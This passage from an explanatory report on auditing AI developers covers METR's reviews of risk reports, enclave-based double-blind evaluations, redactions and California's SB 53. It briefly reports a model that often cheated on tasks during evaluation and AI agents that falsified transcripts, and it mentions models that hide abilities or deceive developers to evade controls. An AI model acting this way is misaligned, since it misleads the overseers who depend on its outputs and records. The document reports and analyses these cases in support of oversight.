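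The survey's wording may also have steered respondents. Its title named the safety level it was meant to rule in or out, and the table with the key question asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could judge such things well. In a trial described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster.

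METR also found gaps in the reasoning. It pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example if models ran every experiment and people only chose the direction. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early warning for other sciences, but that this needed an explicit argument.

METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests indicated that the model could not do research in risky fields of science, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating such a field in the months since its release. The second reason is weaker, since a user who had managed it might keep quiet. Both are reasonable grounds for believing that the risk was low, but much of this evidence appeared after the release, so it can't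 show that Anthropic had good enough grounds when it decided.

The survey form is fairly good evidence that Anthropic relied on the survey, as it said it did. Before any answers came in, the company told staff in the form's opening line that the survey was one of its main inputs on the decision. METR criticised that line because it might influence the answers.

METR published a second version that did not mention the missing answer, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, but it recommended that readers use the original. If an auditor published only the corrected version, readers would not know that the company had made the mistake.

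### What unverifiable answers are worth

METR first used its list of assumptions, which it calls an assurance checklist, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It said the answers increased its confidence that its test results were not misleading. Readers could not judge this because METR redacted details and specific wording from the checklist. Lucas Sato of METR told a reader on the forum LessWrong that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

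Anthropic's similar checklist is public, but the company's answers are not. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm, for instance, that it had not trained the model to hide an ability, that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen internally, and that it had withheld nothing else researchers would consider essential. The last item is a claim of completeness, which is the hardest kind to check.

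A signed answer still provides some evidence. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 developers had a concealed rule and 14 refused to sign a denial. Of the 86 that signed, ten had a concealed rule, so a signature lowers the auditor's estimate of the chance of such a rule from 20% to about 12%. But if a false answer carries no penalty and all 20 sign, 20 of the 96 denials are false, or 21%, and a signature is no evidence that a developer has no concealed rule.

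Questions can also help by prompting work inside the company, as Anthropic's mistaken answer about training showed. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers given on their behalf.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's 2026 pilot, which had also used four companies' statements as evidence. METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated on tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured in skilled human time) that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead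 of its rivals. So when independent measurement fails, an auditor may depend more on the company's own information.

METR warned readers not to treat this evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, and the company had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR understood informally that the review covered only confidentiality, and it changed no conclusions in response.

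### A test that kept both sides' secrets

Hardware can support some of a company's claims, so auditors don't have to take its word for them. Outside testers of a private model have usually had to send their test questions to the company, which could then train its next model on them. The alternative is for the company to share the model's weights, which it almost never does.

In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, and Google announced a test that avoided this choice. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that AVERI could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap. AVERI took the questions from an unused set held by the industry group MLCommons and accepted no payment for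 the work. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

Both tests used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The company prepares its model and the code that runs it, and the tester prepares the questions and the testing code.
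2. The enclave starts, and each side asks it for a certificate, a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Engineers call this hardware attestation, but a chip provides it rather than a manager.
3. Each side can first upload a dummy version of its material, so that the other can check that the code works together.
4. Both sides upload the real material, with trade secrets in the code blacked out if necessary, and then review and approve the code.

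The enclave runs the test only after both parties approve. The blacked-out sections may use only approved functions, none of which can send data over the network. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers, and it gave Google a confidential report.

The pilot fell short of the design in three ways, according to MINT Research, which reviewed the technical report. Google's code contained private components that AVERI could not inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check it. Google's own services signed and verified the certificates, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model also fitted on a single chip, and larger ones will need clusters. Even so, the pilot went well beyond a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first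 double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined makes the software that ran both.

The method can establish that certain code ran on a certain model and produced certain answers. The example developer could run every dangerous-capability test this way and keep the certificates. If the computing logs listed 120 models and an auditor found certificates for only 114, the auditor would know that six had none, without seeing any test questions. But the certificates would not reveal the exception memo or why a manager let the six through. An enclave can only check calculations, so the auditor would have to learn the manager's reasons from documents and people.

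### Limits and how to reduce them

Developers choose the evidence in their own reports. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the models' answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access. A reviewer who tested the filters on public traffic would have missed this gap. METR had not reviewed the sections on such weapons in the February report. The best remedy is for the auditor to pick samples from a complete list, in this case a list of every way people can reach a model, and to ask for the strongest evidence against the company's conclusion. Somebody other than the managers should also be able to order a review. Anthropic's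 Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, had that power over the August report. It had not used it when Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to do so next time.

A company may say that its lawyers' advice explains a decision and that the advice is privileged. The auditor should then ask for the rule that staff followed as a result, rather than the advice itself. The company can state that rule in a separate document without mentioning what the lawyers thought. If it refuses, the auditor can report that the decision remains partly unexplained.

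Sometimes nobody wrote down the reasons for a decision. People asked months later give tidy explanations, partly because they know how things turned out. The auditor can ask each decision-maker separately what they had read by the day of the decision, and check the answers against file-access logs. For future decisions, the company could keep a short log of the evidence, the objections and the result that would have changed the decision. MINT Research reports that Apollo Research has proposed something similar for training, in which developers would document each change they made during a training run, what they had seen beforehand and how they responded.

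Auditors have limited time and staff, so they may be able to check only the claims that a risk report's conclusion depends on. If a report contains 40 claims and each takes two days to check, a full review takes 80 working days, longer than any of METR's three reviews. If the conclusion depends on only five of those claims, checking them takes ten days. The auditor should publish a list of the unchecked claims so that nobody mistakes a partial review for a full one.

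AI systems now produce some of the records auditors rely on, and these can be wrong in ways no employee intended. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, agents had falsified some of the transcripts. In March 2026 METR recommended that Anthropic use several different AI models for important reviews and have people verify their judgments. An auditor can compare a random sample of AI-written summaries with raw logs that the AI could not edit. If 5% of the summaries are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong summary.

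A company may change its practices after the review. METR's May conclusion covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. A later report can also drop a condition that an earlier conclusion relied on. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage assessment was conditional on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. The February 2026 version left out this condition, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it. An auditor should list such conditions, require the company to report when one no longer holds, and put an expiry date on the findings. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will help by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo independent compliance audits every year from 2028.

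Coordinated lying is the hardest kind of deception to overcome. If managers, engineers and log keepers all tell the same false story, more interviews and documents from the company will only confirm it. The auditor needs records held by outsiders, and staff need legal protection to speak. If the example developer rents its computers, the cloud provider's records would show models that are missing from the company's list. A company that owns its machines could falsify its own usage records too, and the auditor would then have to hope that one of the 40 people who know about the exception talks.

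## Stating the findings when evidence must stay confidential

Readers of an audit report usually cannot see the evidence behind it, so the auditor has to state in it how much they checked and how sure they are. Accountants have standard forms for this. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard they use for claims other than financial accounts, an auditor first decides how much work to do and then chooses among four kinds of conclusion.

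### Forms of conclusion

Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, and the auditor states the result positively: "In our opinion, the company tested every model before internal use." Limited assurance takes less work, mostly questions and a review of documents, and the auditor says only that nothing came to their attention to suggest otherwise. An auditor who read the example developer's 114 clean release records could honestly make that limited statement. Readers often take it to mean that there are no problems, so the auditor should state next to it what they did not examine.

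At either level, an unqualified conclusion means the auditor found no important problem. A qualified conclusion means the auditor accepts the company's claim "except for" a problem with clear limits. An adverse conclusion means the auditor rejects the claim. Auditors can also refuse to conclude, which accountants call a disclaimer, when too much evidence is missing to support any view.

| What the auditor has | Conclusion | At the example developer |
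|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence and no important breach | Unqualified | First-use and test dates are in the right order for all 120 releases |
| Enough evidence and a breach with clear limits | Qualified | Staff kept every promise in the framework except the one on testing |
| Enough evidence that the claim is false | Adverse | The claim is "we test every model before internal use" |
| A gap with clear limits | Qualified | The company withholds the computing logs of one team |
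| A gap that could change the whole result | Refusal to conclude | The company withholds all computing logs, so nobody can check the list of releases |

The same six untested releases can lead to a qualified conclusion or an adverse one, depending on which claim the auditor is judging. A company would rather have the auditor judge whether it "complies with its framework", because one broken promise among 40 then looks minor. The auditor can prevent this by giving a separate conclusion on each promise that matters.

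Missing evidence alone never justifies an adverse conclusion, because it does not show that the company's claim is false. To also follow Brundage and colleagues' advice to count an unjustified refusal against the company, the auditor can decline to reach a conclusion, name the evidence the company withheld and state what it would probably have settled. A manager's signed statement cannot replace that evidence, because auditing standards treat such statements as a supplement to other evidence.

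Reports on safety decisions need separate conclusions about the level of risk and the strength of the company's evidence. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) accepted that the risk was very low but called the company's evidence "inadequate to establish this". Readers can use the first conclusion to judge how worried to be about the model and the second to judge how far to trust the company's next report.

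### Being honest about what the report omits

An auditor can describe the limits of the evidence without revealing any of it. For the example developer, a page near the front of the report might contain these statements.

| What readers need to know | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Scope and dates | We examined internal releases in the year to 30 September 2026. We did not examine public products. |
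| Who chose the evidence | Company staff retrieved the documents. We chose the interviewees from a full staff list. |
| What rests on attestation | The company states that no employee raised a concern. We could not confirm this. |
| Refused requests | We asked for the legal department's file on the testing rule. The company withheld it as legal advice. |
| Redactions | The company made 11 cuts. We list the reason for each and say whether it affects a conclusion. |

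METR already does some of this. In the updated version of its May review, METR listed the non-public material it had used, including five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, and tried to mark each conclusion that depended on such material. METR (2025) also found that Anthropic's redactions to its first sabotage report were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. For the next sabotage report, METR (2026) again read the unredacted text and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. Readers who can see only the public version can therefore consult the judgment of a reviewer who has read both.

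The most useful model is the statement about redactions at the top of METR's report on its pilot with four developers. METR wrote that, except where the report notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". If a company had cut something important, METR could have qualified the statement, as an accountant qualifies an opinion. The statement reveals no secrets, and a developer that demands the removal of important information knows that readers will learn something was cut.

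But the auditor decides what counts as important. METR called this judgment subjective, and said companies had removed interesting details that supported its main claims without leading it to qualify the statement. Readers do not learn how many cuts there were. Importance also depends on the question the audit asks. METR was asking whether AI agents could start running without permission. Suppose an auditor of the example developer asks whether its internal models pose a serious risk, and concludes that they do not. The company could remove every mention of the exception, and the auditor could still truthfully write that the cuts were unimportant to that conclusion.

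A policy auditor should add a sentence saying whether any cut conceals a fact that contradicts one of the company's public statements. The report itself should also include a short list of the kinds of material removed. When a reader asked about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato gave such a list on a web forum: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI.

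### One finding in three versions

Suppose the auditor has compared the dates, obtained the memo and confirmed it with the company. The unredacted finding, for the company's board and any regulator entitled to it, might read:

> The company did not keep its published promise to test every model for dangerous capabilities before any internal use. In the year to 30 September 2026, staff used 6 of 120 models before anyone had tested them: R-17, R-31, R-52, R-77, R-90 and R-114. We found these by comparing computing logs with test dates. A memo called "Launch notes, second quarter", which the head of releases signed on 9 April, lets teams skip the tests when a launch is less than five days away. The memo was still in force when we finished our work, and the company did not produce it when we first asked for all exceptions to the testing rule.

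Even this version leaves out anything that could identify an employee who spoke to the auditor. The company can fairly ask for further cuts before publication:

> The company did not keep its published promise to test every model for dangerous capabilities before any internal use. In the year to 30 September 2026, staff used 6 of 120 models (5%) before anyone had tested them. An internal memo, still in force when we finished our work, lets teams skip the tests in some circumstances. The company did not give us the memo when we first asked for all exceptions to the testing rule. At the company's request, we removed the names of the models, the title and author of the memo, and the conditions for skipping the tests, which would reveal its launch schedule. None of these cuts changes the finding.

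A reader has lost some detail but still knows that the company broke its promise, how often, and that it had given permission in writing. Now suppose the company's lawyers edit the text again:

> The company has a procedure for testing models for dangerous capabilities before internal use. In the year to 30 September 2026, staff tested 114 models under this procedure. Every release we examined had the approvals that the company's internal rules require. (The company removed 61 words here because they are commercially sensitive.)

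Every sentence is true, because the exception is one of the company's internal rules, yet most readers would conclude that the company kept its promise. The total of 120 is missing, so 114 looks like all of them, and the standard is now the company's private rules instead of its public ones. The auditor could also say that the cuts did not affect the conclusions, because the lawyers have rewritten those too.

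To keep redactions from distorting the findings, the auditor should fix the conclusions before the company sees a draft and record any later change to them. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report would let a court or regulator confirm later that the company had not altered it. The auditor can also ask a colleague who has not seen the evidence to read the redacted text and say whether the company kept its promise. If the colleague's answer contradicts the full report, the redacted text is misleading.

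### What SB 53 adds to a finding

In California, SB 53 can make it illegal for an AI developer to break a promise in its safety framework, while in many other places doing so is only embarrassing. The law's main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

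The law that the California Legislature passed requires these companies to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, reviews safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and manages the risks of that use. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

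When a company offers a new model to outsiders, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page provides a confidential channel for these internal-use summaries, and the law exempts them from public records requests.

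Neither reporting duty would require the example developer to disclose its exception. A developer that offers a model only to its staff does not have to publish the summary, and a team that skipped the tests may have no assessment to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such duties can reward companies for skipping assessments unless the law also sets a minimum standard for them.

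The auditor's finding would matter under three other parts of the law:

- The company has to comply with its own framework, and it released six models without the tests it had promised.
- It has to publish material changes to the framework, and a standing exception is arguably one.
- It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, and it told the public that it tests every model.

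Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue to recover it. If a court counted each untested release separately, the maximum penalty for those releases would be $6 million, or 1.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. An earlier version of the bill set the cap at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

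The ban on false statements exempts those a company made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This might protect a chief executive who did not know about the exception to the company's promise. An executive who repeated the promise after reading the auditor's letter would find that defence very hard to use, so the auditor should put the finding in a dated letter.

SB 53 requires companies to publish certain documents but lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years. The rule covers the developer's documents, not a private auditor's report, but an audit contract could include the same terms.

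Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and communicate honestly about it. The example developer could bring its practice into line by publishing the exception with a justification. The models would still be untested, but outsiders could then debate whether the exception was acceptable.

### Enforcement so far

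The attorney general does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The attack on Hugging Face was the obvious candidate, but a state official said at a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of incident companies must report involve actual harm, such as injury or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

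At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted this problem. It noted that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A competent audit would supply the missing evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing such laws, likewise concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

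California's November lawsuit against OpenAI uses older laws, but it partly concerns the gap between the company's internal rules and its public assurances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves under its claims of unfair competition and public nuisance.

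The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI had said in October that it would give the office information about the incident. No court has ruled on any of the claims. If the allegation is right, even a state with legal powers can struggle to get evidence that an embedded auditor can see, so a well-documented audit finding is more valuable to the state.

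Illinois has designed a better way to report findings that rest on confidential evidence. From 2028, large developers there will publish redacted summaries of their annual audits and send the full reports to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. A company could still cut too much from the public summary, but officials could compare it with the full report.

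### What to do on finding a concealed rule

The auditor should first confirm that the rule exists, is in force and contradicts something the company has said in public. At the example developer, this requires the memo itself, the dates for all 120 releases, and an account from at least one approver. The auditor should also look for an innocent explanation, such as a published footnote that defines "internal use" more narrowly. If the contract did not already suspend routine deletion, the auditor should ask for a suspension before raising the matter with managers, and should word the request broadly enough not to reveal the subject.

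The auditor then sends the finding in writing to someone at the company who did not approve the exception. Ten working days is a reasonable time to answer. The auditor should ask whether the memo is authentic, which releases relied on it, who approved it, and whether the company will suspend it and test the six models now. The answers may change the finding. For example, if the company discloses a seventh release that relied on the memo, the list of releases was incomplete and the auditor has to go back to the logs.

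The auditor should tell the directors next, and do so directly, because managers who approved an exception have a reason to describe it mildly. If the chief executive signed the memo, the auditor should go to the independent directors first. Once informed, the board can no longer say that it did not know, and it can suspend the exception within a day, correct the public framework, and protect staff from retaliation.

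The attorney general is the natural authority in California, since only that office can seek penalties under SB 53. Ideally, the company reports itself, and the auditor can offer it a short deadline to do so. The auditor publishes last, after the company has had its notice period to correct errors. The report should include the company's reply and any remedy, so that readers can see whether the company fixed the problem quickly or disputed it for months.

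### When confidentiality conflicts with public danger

That order works only when there is time. Suppose the company tests the six models and finds that one, which 300 employees are still using, succeeds at a dangerous task in 20 of 50 attempts. That is 40%, and the limit is 10%. The same day, the auditor should ask the company to withdraw the model and, at the same time, tell the board. If the model is still in use a day later, the auditor should tell an authority.

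The confidentiality agreement may forbid auditors from disclosing a danger they find, and there are serious reasons to obey it. Developers will not open their files to auditors who break their word whenever they feel alarmed, and an auditor who has seen only part of the evidence may have misjudged the danger. But the people at risk never agreed to the contract, and the company should not be able to use it to keep them in danger.

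The auditor can manage this conflict more easily by treating disclosure to an authority separately from disclosure to the public. An official can keep a secret and has the power to act, so a reasonable belief that the danger is serious should be enough to justify telling one. Publication can't be undone and may help an attacker, so it should require stronger evidence and happen only after the authorities have failed to respond. Even then, the auditor can reveal that the danger exists without giving the technical details.

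The audit contract should include a clause that lets the auditor disclose evidence in confidence to named authorities at any time. Without that clause, the auditor needs legal advice before disclosing anything. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it may not stop a company from suing for breach of contract.

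SB 53 helps only a little. The Office of Emergency Services must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, including auditors, but it may choose whether to review them. A dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone probably does not count as an incident. For a broken testing promise, the attorney general is again the better choice.

An auditor who cannot persuade the company, has no contract clause to rely on and does not want to risk a lawsuit can still resign. The auditor should do so publicly, stating that they have refused to issue a conclusion and that confidentiality terms prevent them from explaining why.
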